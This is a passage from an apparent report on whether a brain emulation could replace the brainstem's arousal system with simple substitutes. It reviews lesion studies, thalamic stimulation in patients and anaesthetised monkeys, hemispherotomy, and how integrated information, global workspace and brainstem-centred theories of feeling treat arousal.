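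Damaged brains also adapt. Cats that recovered over a month had time to adjust their synapses and receptors, and mice that never had serotonin could adapt as they grew up. He and colleagues describe rats that recovered from a coma caused by a small brainstem stroke while connections between their arousal nuclei and deeper forebrain structures grew stronger. An emulation with frozen synapses could not adapt in these ways, so its closest counterpart is an animal in the first minutes after a loss. The evidence covers that case for noradrenaline and histamine, since switching off their cells with light had little or no effect on ordinary waking. The evidence for combined losses is weaker because it comes from lesions, which give the rest of the brain time to adjust. However, a frozen emulation with sensible fixed settings has less to adjust to than an injured animal, since its synapses still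 receive roughly the chemical levels they were used to.

Most of these experiments measure wakefulness, not consciousness. The exceptions are the human cases of narcolepsy, missing noradrenaline and partly blocked acetylcholine. They make it very likely that no single one of these signals has to be at normal strength for a person to be conscious. The signals may still contribute to experience, since atropine lowered people's mood even at doses that left them able to talk.

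## Can artificial stimulation stand in for the arousal system?

Lesions can show that the cortex needs a signal, but not how simple that signal can be. Stimulation experiments give better evidence on this, because the experimenter gives an unconscious person or animal something much cruder than the brain's own signals, such as a train of identical electrical pulses or a dose of a drug. Pulses to the right part of the thalamus have woken anaesthetised monkeys. In every success so far, though, most of the arousal system was still there. Where surgeons have cut cortex off from that system completely, the cortex has stayed in a state resembling deep sleep for years.

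### Electrodes in patients

In the late 1960s Rolf Hassler and his team implanted electrodes in an unresponsive patient's right pallidum, a deep brain structure that inhibits the thalamus, and in the front of the left thalamus. According to *Memories without Survival* (Meier, 2023), the patient opened his eyes, moved spontaneously and made unintelligible sounds, and Hassler's team judged that his level of consciousness had definitely improved. Zhou and colleagues report that the improvement faded after 19 days. The patient's behaviour and EEG are stronger evidence of wakefulness than of awareness, since patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes.

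The mesocircuit hypothesis, which Nicholas Schiff proposed later, gives a reason for choosing these targets. The striatum, a deep brain structure, normally restrains the pallidum, but widespread injury deprives it of excitation. The pallidum then inhibits the thalamus more strongly, the thalamus excites the cortex less, and the cortex sends even less excitation to the striatum. Pulses to the thalamus could break this cycle, but only if enough of the loop has survived to start running again.

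Zhou and colleagues list one patient in a minimally conscious state, probably the one Schiff and colleagues described in 2007. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides, and the patient's score on the arousal part of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard bedside test of responsiveness, rose over six months. Most later trials targeted a smaller area within the central thalamus, the centromedian-parafascicular complex. The table shows part of Zhou and colleagues' overview, with all scores on the same scale.

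| Site | Patients | Follow-up | What counted as improvement | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central thalamus | 8 | 6 months | Higher score | 3 |
| Central thalamus and pallidum | 5 | 11 months | Higher score | 2 |
| Centromedian-parafascicular | 37 | 1 year | At least 3 points higher | 12 |
| Centromedian-parafascicular | 9 | 6 months | Higher score | 3 |
| Centromedian-parafascicular | 9 | 1 month | At least 1 point higher | 3 |
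| Centromedian-parafascicular, right side only | 4 | 1 month | At least 1 point higher | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies of stimulating the centromedian-parafascicular complex and found a response rate of 45 per cent (38 of 85 patients). This rate is hard to interpret because the criteria for response differed (a gain of one point in a month is much easier to achieve than three points in a year), some patients improve without treatment, and there has been no large randomised trial. A comparison cited by He and colleagues found that more patients regained consciousness within a year with stimulation than with conservative treatment, especially among those who were already minimally conscious. A double-blind crossover trial now under way compares stimulating the complex with stimulating the central lateral nucleus, a neighbouring part of the central thalamus.

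Gentler methods have had mixed results. Ultrasound aimed at the central thalamus raised scores over a week in a group of ten patients. A randomised trial of stimulation of the vagus nerve through the skin found no difference between the groups, and researchers stopped a multicentre trial of weak direct current to the frontal cortex early because it showed no overall benefit. In another randomised trial, electrical pulses to the median nerve, in the arm, improved the rate of recovery at six months. But nobody knows exactly how stimulating this nerve wakes the brain, so we can infer little from the trial about what signal the cortex needs.

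### Monkeys under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia makes a better experiment than brain injury because the animal's brain is healthy, the drug dose can stay constant, and the experimenter can switch the pulses on and off.

Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus modulates consciousness via layer-specific control of cortex*, roused anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the central lateral nucleus at 50 pulses a second, which also restored waking patterns of activity in the cortex. The effect depended on both the site and the frequency of stimulation. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* shows that arousal varied across 90 stimulation sites in one of these animals.

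Bastos and colleagues (2021) used electrodes with several contacts to stimulate the intralaminar and mediodorsal nuclei, near the middle of the thalamus, in macaques under propofol. The drug had made neurons in the cortex and thalamus alternate slowly between active and silent states. Stimulation reversed this and restored wakeful behaviour, according to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*.

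Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, included the most informative control. Each of their two macaques had a single lead with four contacts. One contact lay in the centromedian nucleus and another in the ventrolateral nucleus, which belongs to the same thalamus but has more to do with movement. They held the propofol constant and scored arousal on a scale from 0 to 11:

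| Condition | Arousal score |
|---|---|
| Awake | 11 |
| Propofol | 0 |
| Propofol, weak central stimulation | 3 |
| Propofol, strong central stimulation | 9 |
| Propofol, weak or strong ventrolateral stimulation | 0 |

With strong central stimulation, both animals opened their eyes, moved their limbs and breathed spontaneously. Correlations between distant cortical regions almost returned to their waking pattern. Correlations between the thalamus and the cortex also rose, but not to waking values.

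Tasserie and colleagues also looked for signs of awareness. They played tone sequences that broke a rule the monkey could learn only by following many sequences, such as a run of identical tones when nearly every earlier run had ended on a different tone. In awake monkeys such a violation activates a wide network of cortical areas, and under propofol this response is disorganised or absent. Central stimulation restored a broad response. This is better evidence than open eyes but still indirect, because the monkeys can't report whether they noticed anything. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the team did not run the tone test during ventrolateral stimulation under anaesthesia, which leaves a gap in the control.

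*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* reports a similar result for another measure, integrated information, which is roughly the information that brain regions carry jointly. It fell in macaques under propofol and recovered when central thalamic stimulation woke them.

These experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants to replace the arousal system with something simple. A regular pulse train carries no information about the animal's body or surroundings, yet it produced waking behaviour. But the pulses did not act on the cortex alone. In Tasserie and colleagues' scans, strong central stimulation also activated the hypothalamus, the midbrain and the basal forebrain, including the nucleus basalis with its acetylcholine cells. Heart rate and blood pressure changed as well, and in one monkey both clearly rose. The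 pulses may therefore have restarted the animal's own arousal system, which then produced much of the waking behaviour, so the experiments don't show that pulses could replace that system.

### The wrong frequency

Stimulating the central thalamus can also make an animal less responsive. *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus* reports experiments on sleeping, unanaesthetised animals. At 10 pulses a second, four of seven animals froze, as in an absence seizure, and went back to sleep when the pulses ended. Five of the seven showed slow spike-and-wave discharges, which usually accompany loss of consciousness. At 40 pulses a second, four of seven animals woke and explored, and at 100 a second four of six did.

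The lower rate delivers fewer pulses, but it produced a different effect with its own abnormal rhythm, rather than a weaker version of the same effect. This can also happen in an animal that is already awake. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, cites a primate in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus at some frequencies produced periods of disturbed consciousness resembling absence seizures. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) developed this into a method for deliberately lowering consciousness in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*.

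If an emulation replaced the brainstem's drive with a simple rhythmic input to the thalamus, its builder would therefore have to choose the frequency carefully. Dehaene and Changeux's model uses a constant current, which has no frequency to choose, but the experiments don't show that such a current would put a real thalamus into its waking state.

At 100 pulses a second, all six animals developed a waking EEG, but only four woke and explored. An animal can therefore have a waking EEG without being awake, just as people given atropine can have a slowed EEG while awake.

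### Drugs as settings

Drugs are closer to what most brain models do, because they change a chemical setting but not the pattern of pulses. Carbachol, for example, activates acetylcholine receptors. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* cites an experiment, probably the one Pal and colleagues published in 2018, in which carbachol delivered to the prefrontal cortex of rats reversed anaesthesia caused by the gas sevoflurane.

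A single chemical in one part of the cortex could overcome a general anaesthetic. This is perhaps the best support for a simple chemical setting, because the drug did not reproduce the timing of natural acetylcholine release. But the rats still had all their arousal nuclei, and the prefrontal cortex sends axons to some of them, so the drug might have woken the rats partly by that route.

The best evidence in people is for amantadine, which indirectly increases dopamine signalling. He and colleagues describe a placebo-controlled trial in which Giacino and colleagues (2012) tested it in 184 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after severe head injury. Patients on amantadine recovered faster, regardless of how long they had been ill or their condition at the start. The benefit may disappear when treatment stops. Zhou and colleagues consider amantadine the only drug for these disorders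 with the highest grade of evidence, and that evidence covers only injuries from physical trauma.

Amantadine resembles a small, constant increase in an emulation's dopamine setting. The trial showed that such an increase can speed up recovery, but not that the drug can wake a patient whose arousal system is gone. It may not be able to, because it works indirectly and so probably depends on surviving dopamine cells. Brain scans of some minimally conscious patients show depleted dopamine terminals, and patients with greater depletion score lower on the recovery scale.

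Other drugs have done less well. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill that strengthens the effect of GABA, can paradoxically make patients more responsive, but it did so in only 4 of 84 patients, and only briefly. In a controlled trial with 12 patients, brain scans showed that methylphenidate, which boosts dopamine and noradrenaline, strengthened the link between the ventral tegmental area and the back of the cortex. This change alone doesn't show that the patients recovered.

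### Cortex without any ascending input

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, leaves living cortex disconnected from the arousal system. Surgeons cut the fibres that connect the diseased cortex to the brainstem, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the other hemisphere, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere keeps its connections, and the patient remains awake and conscious.

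Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had this operation. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and only the back part of a hemisphere in the other three. The team compared waking EEGs recorded up to a year before surgery with waking EEGs recorded 7 to 35 months after it, and excluded any stretch with epileptic discharges.

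Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the EEG's power falls as frequency rises. If power is proportional to f^β, doubling the frequency f divides the power by 4 when the exponent β is −2, and by 8 when it is −3. A more negative exponent therefore means a slower EEG. The exponent usually becomes more negative in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state.

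After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. Compared with values from 44 healthy children, it fell in the range of deep sleep, between stages N2 and N3. The exponent of the cortex on the other side stayed closest to the waking range. That side had also lost its connections to the isolated cortex but had kept its subcortical input, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slowing in the isolated cortex to the loss of subcortical input.

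The state was not ordinary sleep. The isolated cortex had no spindles, which need the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children. It also did not regain waking rhythms, whereas some cats regained them within a month of a midbrain cut. The isolated cortex was cut off from the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain as well as the brainstem, and it was still in this state up to three years after surgery.

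Because the surgery removes input from the thalamus along with the neuromodulators, the study can't show which loss caused the slow waves. The cortex was also diseased, and its EEG was already slightly slow before the operation.

Slow waves also do not prove that experience is absent. In a survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no experience in about 70 per cent of cases during N3 sleep and some experience in the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the isolated cortex has reduced awareness or none.

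Brain scans give mixed evidence about whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examined eight isolated hemispheres and found that the default-mode network, a set of regions active during daydreaming and remembering, still fluctuated together as it does in healthy people. Other regions normally become less active when this network becomes more active, but in the isolated hemispheres this effect was weaker. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not as proof of it. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of two children, used a computer classifier that matched the isolated hemisphere to the minimally conscious state.

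The EEG evidence seems stronger to me than the scan evidence, because the default-mode network can also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma.

An isolated hemisphere corresponds to an emulation with no thalamus and every neuromodulator set to zero. Even replacement level 1, with its fixed waking values, would supply more than that. So the operation shows that isolated cortex falls into slow waves and needs some substitute for its lost input, but it doesn't show that a simple substitute would fail.

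### Stimulating is not replacing

Meier distinguishes stimulating a brain area, which acts on networks that are still largely intact, from replacing the arousal system, which would mean exchanging the entire structure for a substitute. This distinction applies to every success above. Hassler's team wanted the undamaged part of the system to resume its own activity, and Meier argues that later studies did no more than this.

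The facts fit his reading. The anaesthetised monkeys and rats still had their whole arousal system, and most of the patients still had part of theirs. Even in people who died of brain injuries, autopsies that He and colleagues cite found only 17 per cent fewer serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe and 29 per cent fewer noradrenaline cells in the locus coeruleus.

Meier also argues that a working prosthesis is improbable because the arousal system is so complex. This is a good reason for pessimism about prostheses for patients, but a weaker one for emulations. An electrode can reach only a few cubic millimetres of tissue, while the builder of an emulation can change the settings of every simulated cell.

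The remaining case for a simple substitute is therefore modest. Pulses that carry no information can restore waking behaviour and at least one indirect sign of awareness, as long as the rest of the system is there to respond. One acetylcholine-like drug in one region can do something similar. But acetylcholine did not activate isolated cortex in the older cat experiments, and nobody has tried combining several chemical settings with an excitatory drive on a cortex without its arousal nuclei.

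The experiment that would close the gap needs an animal with a healthy cortex and thalamus, no anaesthetic in its blood, and every arousal nucleus silenced. Experimenters would first record the activity of the nuclei while the animal was awake. After silencing them, they would drive the cortex and thalamus artificially in three ways, all with the same average strength:

- a constant signal, as at replacement level 1;
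- a playback of the recorded signals, which vary but take no account of what is happening now, much like level 2;
- a signal computed from the animal's current brain activity and bodily state, as at level 4.

If the animal woke under the constant signal and responded to tones that broke the rules, fixed settings would be enough for wakefulness and for that sign of awareness. If it did so only under the third signal, the feedback would matter. If it never woke, the substitute would lack something needed for waking.

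Nobody can yet silence all these cells at once and deliver several modulators across a whole cortex. A more practical version would involve patients like one Meier cites, a 62-year-old woman in a coma after a head injury. Scans indicated that the ascending fibres from her brainstem, and only those, were completely severed. If pulses to the thalamus or basal forebrain woke such a patient, the brainstem could not have supplied the signal through its usual fibres, and she might be able to say what she experienced. Her hypothalamus and basal forebrain would still be working, so the result would apply only to the brainstem's part of the arousal system.

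## Why do some theories count the arousal system as only an enabling condition?

Suppose that pulses to the thalamus did wake a patient with severed brainstem fibres. Her recovery would not settle whether her brainstem had earlier been part of her experience or had only made it possible. Integrated information theory and global workspace theory, two of the leading theories of consciousness, both favour the view that it only made experience possible. The argument for that view has four steps:

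1. Consciousness requires the arousal system.
2. The arousal system does not fix what a person is conscious of.
3. It is therefore a background condition and no part of the physical basis of experience.
4. So anything that has the same effect on the cortex would do as well.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch explains this view for general readers in the Scientific American article *The Footprints of Consciousness*. He describes one brain region as a switch with separate positions for waking, dreaming and deep sleep, while the neocortex (most of the cortex) generates particular contents, such as the orange of a sunset or the pain of a toothache.

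### What consciousness requires

The lesion experiments support only a qualified version of the claim that consciousness requires the arousal system. Damage to the upper pons can cause coma, but people remain conscious without orexin or without noradrenaline. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* (Berlucchi and Marzi, 2019) describes each arousal pathway as sufficient by itself to sustain wakefulness, and only the orexin pathway as necessary. Both claims look too strong. The experiments removed one or a few pathways at a time, so they can't show that any single one is enough. People without orexin are awake for roughly the normal amount of time, though in fragments, so orexin doesn't seem necessary either.

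Some researchers doubt that the cortex always needs arousal input. In *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018) cite work, including a 2016 review by Koch and colleagues, suggesting that the right parts of the cortex could support consciousness without this input if they were active enough on their own.

Dreams are relevant evidence because people have them while their monoamine cells are less active or silent. Berlucchi and Marzi give estimates that people dream during 80 per cent of REM sleep and 50 per cent of non-REM sleep. If REM sleep takes up a fifth of the night, people dream for 56 per cent of it and are unconscious for the other 44 per cent, which is the figure Berlucchi and Marzi report.

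It is easier to defend the weaker claim that consciousness requires a cortex that is ready to respond, and that the arousal nuclei normally make it ready. Dreaming supports this enabling view. Dreamers have experiences while the locus coeruleus is silent, so its firing can't be part of the physical basis of every experience. It could still be part of some experiences, such as alarm at a car horn.

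### Influences from outside

The arousal system affects what people experience, since atropine lowers their mood. But something can affect experience without being part of its physical basis. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, uses the retina as an example. Activity in the retina usually determines what a person sees, but people who lose their retinas as adults still have vivid visual images and dreams. People with damage to the cortical areas for colour can no longer see, remember, imagine or dream in colour. Tononi concludes that these areas contribute directly to the experience of colour and the retina does not.

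Dreams provide a similar test for the arousal nuclei. The locus coeruleus is almost silent in REM sleep, so if its firing were part of the basis of fear, people should feel no fear then. But nightmares often occur in REM sleep. By this test, the noradrenaline and serotonin cells resemble the retina. The test can't be applied in the same way to the acetylcholine cells, which are highly active in REM sleep, or to the dopamine cells, which probably are too. It also doesn't show whether fear feels the same with and without noradrenaline.

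*Dendritic integration theory* proposes that cortical and thalamo-cortical processing interact within single pyramidal cells. If that is right, the state of consciousness and its contents do not depend on two separate systems, and turning up a "state" setting could also change how a cell handles its content. The theory concerns the thalamus more than the brainstem, though, so it challenges the enabling view only indirectly.

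### Two meanings of "background"

Whether the arousal system counts as only an enabling condition depends on how one defines the physical basis of experience, which neuroscientists call the neural correlate of consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers analysed the idea in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000). In the definition that Farisco and colleagues quote, it is a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under conditions C, for the corresponding states of consciousness. "Minimal" excludes any part that is not directly involved. Conditions C cover whatever else is required, which can include a working arousal system. Chalmers also distinguishes the core correlate, which contains only the central processes, from the total correlate, which contains everything physically required.

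So the arousal system counts as a background condition partly by definition, but that doesn't justify leaving it out of an emulation. The core correlate is sufficient for consciousness only when conditions C hold, and an emulation of the core alone would not meet them. Farisco and colleagues warn that a simulation may lack neuromodulation, and that its synapses may then behave differently from those of a living brain. They also think that simulating the neural correlates of consciousness is not the same as simulating consciousness.

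Koch and colleagues, as Berlucchi and Marzi summarise them, use "background" for factors that keep the cortex excitable without contributing directly to the content of experience. Chalmers uses "background state" for an overall state of consciousness, such as being awake, dreaming or under hypnosis, and he allows that such states can have their own neural correlates. Activity in the arousal system changes with several of these states, so it could be a neural correlate in Chalmers's sense and only a background factor in Koch's.

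The usual experiments can't show whether the arousal system is part of experience or only enables it. They compare trials on which a person sees a faint face with trials on which the person misses the same face. Suppose activity in a cortical area is 10 on the seen trials and 5 on the missed ones, while activity in the locus coeruleus is 8 on both because the person is equally awake throughout. The difference is 5 for the cortex and 0 for the locus coeruleus. The locus coeruleus would show no difference whether it only enabled the person's experience or was a constant part of it.

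### Tononi's nine elements

Tononi has a different reason for excluding the arousal system. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information, and the quantity Φ (phi) measures it. To calculate the 2004 version of Φ for a set of elements:

- Divide the set into two parts, A and B.
- Replace A's outputs with random noise that covers every possible pattern, and measure in bits how much B's response depends on which pattern A sent.
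- Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
- Repeat this for every way of dividing the set, and find the weakest division, where the total is lowest relative to what the smaller part could carry. Φ is the total at that division.

A complex is a set of elements with Φ above zero that is not inside a larger set with higher Φ. Only the elements of a complex contribute to its experience, though elements outside it can send it signals.

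Tononi modeled the cortex and thalamus as eight elements with varied connections, and the arousal system as one "reticular" element that gave all eight a common input. The eight had a Φ of 61 bits, but all nine together had only 10. The eight therefore still formed a complex that excluded the reticular element.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose each element is either on or off and so carries at most 1 bit. If the reticular element is separated from the other eight, at most 1 bit passes from it to them and nothing comes back. If the eight are divided into two groups of four, up to 4 bits can pass each way, or 8 in total. Relative to the capacity of the smaller part, the separation of the reticular element scores at most 1 and the division into fours can score 2. As long as the eight are well connected, the reticular element is the weak link and limits the Φ of the nine to 1 bit. (Tononi's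 elements evidently carry more than 1 bit each, so his totals are higher.)

Tononi infers that the reticular formation may act mostly like "an external on-switch or as a transient booster of thalamocortical firing". The simulation supports this only if the brainstem is wired roughly like the model, with signals running mainly from the reticular element to the other eight. If the eight elements also sent signals back, separating the reticular element could score above 1, and it might join the complex. Real arousal nuclei do receive such signals. The locus coeruleus, for example, receives them from the prefrontal cortex and amygdala.

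Another of Tononi's networks is a partial answer. It had three short chains that left the main complex and returned to it, like the loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back. The chains raised the Φ of the main complex from 61 to 63 bits but stayed outside it, because the whole network had a Φ of only 10 bits. *Consciousness* (2015), a later statement of the theory, likewise treats such loops as influencing experience without contributing directly to it. But Tononi describes no network in which an element sends signals to the whole complex and also receives signals back, as the locus coeruleus does.

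*Network analysis of the human structural connectome including the brainstem* gives another reason for caution. In its map of the fibres in the human brain, the brainstem was one of the most highly connected regions by every measure, and the paper recommends that theories of consciousness give it more attention. However, the map treats the brainstem as one region, so it doesn't show which connections belong to the arousal nuclei. A highly connected region also isn't necessarily part of the complex. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but Tononi excludes it because its patches work largely independently, and damage to it has little effect on consciousness.

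Tononi expects Φ in the brain to be highest over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and in the Colangelo model the effect of acetylcholine fades within hundreds of milliseconds. These timescales overlap, so slowness alone is a weak reason to exclude neuromodulators. Tononi notes that the contribution of the basal forebrain, one part of the arousal system, is hard to assess, because it is difficult to tell exactly what inactivating it does and people are unreliable judges of how rich their own experience is.

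### One brainstem and two hemispheres

Split-brain patients provide some evidence from real brains. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. According to Tononi, each hemisphere then has its own private experience, although both still share a brainstem. If he is right, a shared arousal system is not enough to make two cortices into one subject. This is what one would expect if that system lies outside the physical basis of experience.

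But Tononi also reports that the hemispheres seem to share some information, such as emotional arousal, probably through common subcortical inputs. This observation fits both accounts of the brainstem's role. If the brainstem only enables feeling, it sends a similar signal to two subjects, and each feels the result in its own cortex. If it helps to constitute feeling, as in the subcortical model of Sal-Sarria and colleagues, the two subjects might share part of the feeling itself.

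### What the chemicals do inside the cortex

Even if the brainstem cells lie outside the complex, their chemicals act on cells inside it. In Tononi's theory, the quality of an experience depends on how strongly the elements of the complex affect one another. He predicts that if these interactions changed, the same blue-selective neurons would produce a different experience when they fired. Neuromodulators change such interactions, as acetylcholine does in the Krishnan model. A poor substitute for the brainstem's signals could therefore change what blue looks like.

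Sleep is a more drastic example. Tononi describes simulations of part of the visual cortex and thalamus that he made with Sean Hill. In the waking mode, the network responded differently to different disturbances, but in the sleep mode it responded to all of them in much the same way, with the whole network switching into either the active or the silent phase of the slow oscillation. Tononi argues that changing a few parameters can greatly reduce Φ while every connection stays in place.

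This is the intermediate view from the start of the report, on which the builder can discard the nuclei but has to reproduce their chemical effects. The builder may also play back recorded arousal signals, but not recorded cortical activity. Tononi predicts that a brain would be unconscious if its synapses were blocked while an outside device made every neuron fire exactly as in a conscious brain. Playing back the arousal signals avoids this problem because the cortical cells still affect one another.

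### The workspace version

Global workspace theory gives the arousal system a similar role for a different reason. On this theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when a wide network of cortical areas makes it available throughout the brain. Tasserie and colleagues say that the brainstem's reticular nuclei and the thalamus coordinate this process. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the arousal current set how long a stimulus had to last to cause ignition. The current only made it easier or harder for the network to broadcast the stimulus.

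However, a threshold also determines which stimuli become conscious. Suppose a drowsy person smells faint smoke. The first whiff might be too weak to cause ignition but might trigger a burst from the locus coeruleus, which lowers the threshold so that the person notices the second whiff. An emulation with a fixed threshold would be no more likely to notice the second whiff than the first. Although the locus coeruleus is only a cause in this example, replacing it with a constant changes what the emulation is conscious of.

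Berlucchi and Marzi describe a common view in cognitive neuroscience that emotions become conscious through the same cortical broadcasting as everything else, and that subcortical processes are necessary but not sufficient for emotional experience. If so, an emulation whose cortex received no signals about threats or the state of its body would have little emotion to broadcast. It could be conscious but lack much of its original's emotional life, even though under the workspace theory the arousal system is only an enabling condition.

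### Conventional computers

A builder who uses integrated information theory to justify replacing the nuclei also has to contend with its current proponents' view that an emulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious, however the builder handled arousal. Falling Walls' *How Neuroscience Explains The Rise of Experience from the Brain*, a summary of a talk by Koch, describes consciousness as widespread among animals "but not in computer models of the brain". The title of his later book, discussed in Brain Science's *Christof Koch on the Neuroscience of Consciousness (BS 163)*, includes the claim that consciousness "Can't Be Computed".

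This is because, in this theory, experience corresponds to the causal structure of a physical thing and not to a function it performs, as *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* explains. Two emulated neurons that excite each other are numbers in a computer's memory, which a processor reads and rewrites. The physical parts that affect one another are transistors, and their wiring is the same whether the machine runs a brain emulation or a weather forecast. The theory therefore applies to the chip's causal structure, which is very different from a brain's.

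This is compatible with Tononi's 2004 claim that people should be able to build conscious artefacts out of any material, because the parts of such an artefact would still have to affect one another physically, much as neurons do. On a machine with a separate physical unit for every neuron, the question of the arousal system would matter again, and an external signal might well replace that system.

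A builder could accept Tononi's conclusion about the brainstem but reject his theory's conclusion about computers. The builder would then need another reason to exclude the brainstem, and global workspace theory provides one. This theory is also much more favourable to the idea that emulations could be conscious, because it explains consciousness by what the brain does with information, and a computer can do the same things.

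### Janitors

Much of the criticism of the enabling view concerns an older, cruder version. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought the mechanisms essential to a conscious person's planned action lay in the upper brainstem and hypothalamus. Most neurologists of his time disagreed and, according to Berlucchi and Marzi, gave the reticular system at most a menial role, like that of janitors who warm up university classrooms.

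Berlucchi and Marzi call it a fallacy to treat the ascending system as a mere "energizer" of the cortex. They point out that orexin helps coordinate the several ascending pathways, so each can work differently in different emotional and motivational conditions, "thus possibly influencing some dimension of consciousness".

This is a good argument against a single energiser, but a weaker one against the enabling view, because an enabling system can have many parts with different jobs. A university can have one janitor who heats the classrooms and another who keeps the cold store at 4 degrees. Neither is part of any lecture, but if the university replaced both with one thermostat set to 20 degrees, the samples in the cold store would spoil, and the biology lecture that needed them would go badly. A substitute for an enabling system with many parts would then need many parts too.

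### Causes and constituents

An experiment that separated the causes of an experience from its constituents would settle the dispute directly. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, for distinguishing the components of a mechanism from things that merely affect it. Something is a component if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes it. Blocking a piston stops a car's engine, and running the engine faster makes the piston move faster, so the piston is a component. Turning the ignition key also stops the engine, but running the engine faster doesn't turn the key.

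The arousal nuclei and experience can affect each other even if the nuclei are only a cause of experience and not part of its physical basis. Changing the activity of the locus coeruleus changes how alert an animal is, and a frightening event makes the locus coeruleus fire. But the heart is also linked to experience in both directions. Fear makes it race, and a suddenly racing heart can be frightening, yet neither of the two theories counts the heart as part of the physical basis of fear.

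Experimenters also can't change an experience without changing the brain. A frightening picture affects the cortex and brainstem together, so experimenters can't tell whether the fear itself changed the locus coeruleus or the picture changed it by another route. Jakob Hohwy and Tim Bayne discussed this general problem of separating causes from constituents in 2015. It also affects research on the cortex, but is worse for the arousal nuclei because they are connected to almost all of the brain.

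An emulation would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could run one with simulated nuclei, record every signal the nuclei send to the rest of the brain, then delete the nuclei and play the signals back. With the same sensory input and random noise, the cortex would go through exactly the same states. The emulation would say the same things even if the nuclei had been constituents of the experience and deleting them had removed some of it. Its reports therefore could not settle whether the nuclei were constituents or only an enabling condition.

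Evidence can show that a substitute for the arousal system has the same effect on the cortex, but concluding that the experience is also the same requires a theory that locates experience in the cortex. This dependence on a theory is the weak point in the claim that any substitute with the same effect on the cortex would be enough.

### What an enabling view lets a builder simplify

If the enabling view is right, replacement level 5 is unnecessary, because the cells of the nuclei contribute nothing of their own. How much further a builder can simplify depends on whether the emulation only needs to be conscious of something or needs to have the experiences the original person would have had.

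| Theory | To be conscious at all | To have the original's experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Probably level 1 | Level 4, because the threshold affects which contents become conscious |
| Integrated information theory, with a physical unit for each neuron | Probably level 1 | Level 4, because the settings change how cortical cells affect one another |
| Integrated information theory, on a conventional computer | No level is enough | No level is enough |

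Level 1 is only probable, because nobody has shown that constant settings can keep a real cortex awake without its arousal nuclei. The level 4 entries assume a version with many outputs.

Oxygen supply is also an enabling condition, and an emulation could probably represent it with a few numbers, because small changes in a healthy person's supply make little difference to what the cortex does. The arousal system's signals, however, change within seconds, differ between regions and affect which synapses learn. Replacing them with a constant value would leave out these effects, even if the locus coeruleus is not itself conscious.

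## Why do other theories hold that the brainstem helps constitute feeling?

Theories that start from hunger, pain and fear give the brainstem a bigger role than theories that start from perception, such as global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp, Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms have all argued, on different grounds, that some activity in the upper brainstem is itself felt, and that a creature could feel something with little or no cortex. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls this a minority view and notes that researchers more often treat the upper brainstem as an enabling condition for feeling, but says current evidence doesn't rule out the minority view.

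*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) blames the disagreement on the distinction between the level and the contents of consciousness. Nineteenth-century anatomists placed the mind in the cortex and thought sensation kept it awake. When Moruzzi and Magoun found that arousal has its own route up the brainstem, researchers still placed the contents in the cortex but assigned the level to the brainstem. Solms thinks this was a way of saving the old theory, and that being awake already feels like something. If he is right, replacing the arousal system with a number also replaces part of the emulation's experience.

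Some of the structures in these theories lie outside the arousal system. The most important are the superior colliculus, which sits in the roof of the midbrain and helps an animal turn towards things around it, and the periaqueductal grey, a tube of cells around the midbrain's fluid channel. An emulation of only the cortex and thalamus would lack both.

### Where needs, targets and actions meet

A thirsty deer that sees a wolf beside a stream can't drink and run at the same time. To choose, it has to take into account where the water and the wolf are, how thirsty and frightened it is, and which way it can run. Merker (2007) argued that the brain combines this information at the top of the brainstem and that this process is the basis of consciousness.

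According to *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing of pregnant livestock animals*, Merker defined consciousness as the processes that come between building a "world space" from the senses and moving about in it. Feelings, moods and motives are part of these processes because they bias the animal's decisions. He located the essential parts between the superior colliculus and the hypothalamus, together with the midbrain's reticular formation, which is part of the arousal system. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* summarizes his view as being that these mechanisms are sufficient for experience even without a cortex.

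Solms adopts much of this. He describes the periaqueductal grey as the place where the results of perception, action and need come together and the animal decides what to do next. Signals from the cortex also end up there, so the periaqueductal grey processes the cortex's output even though it lies below the cortex.

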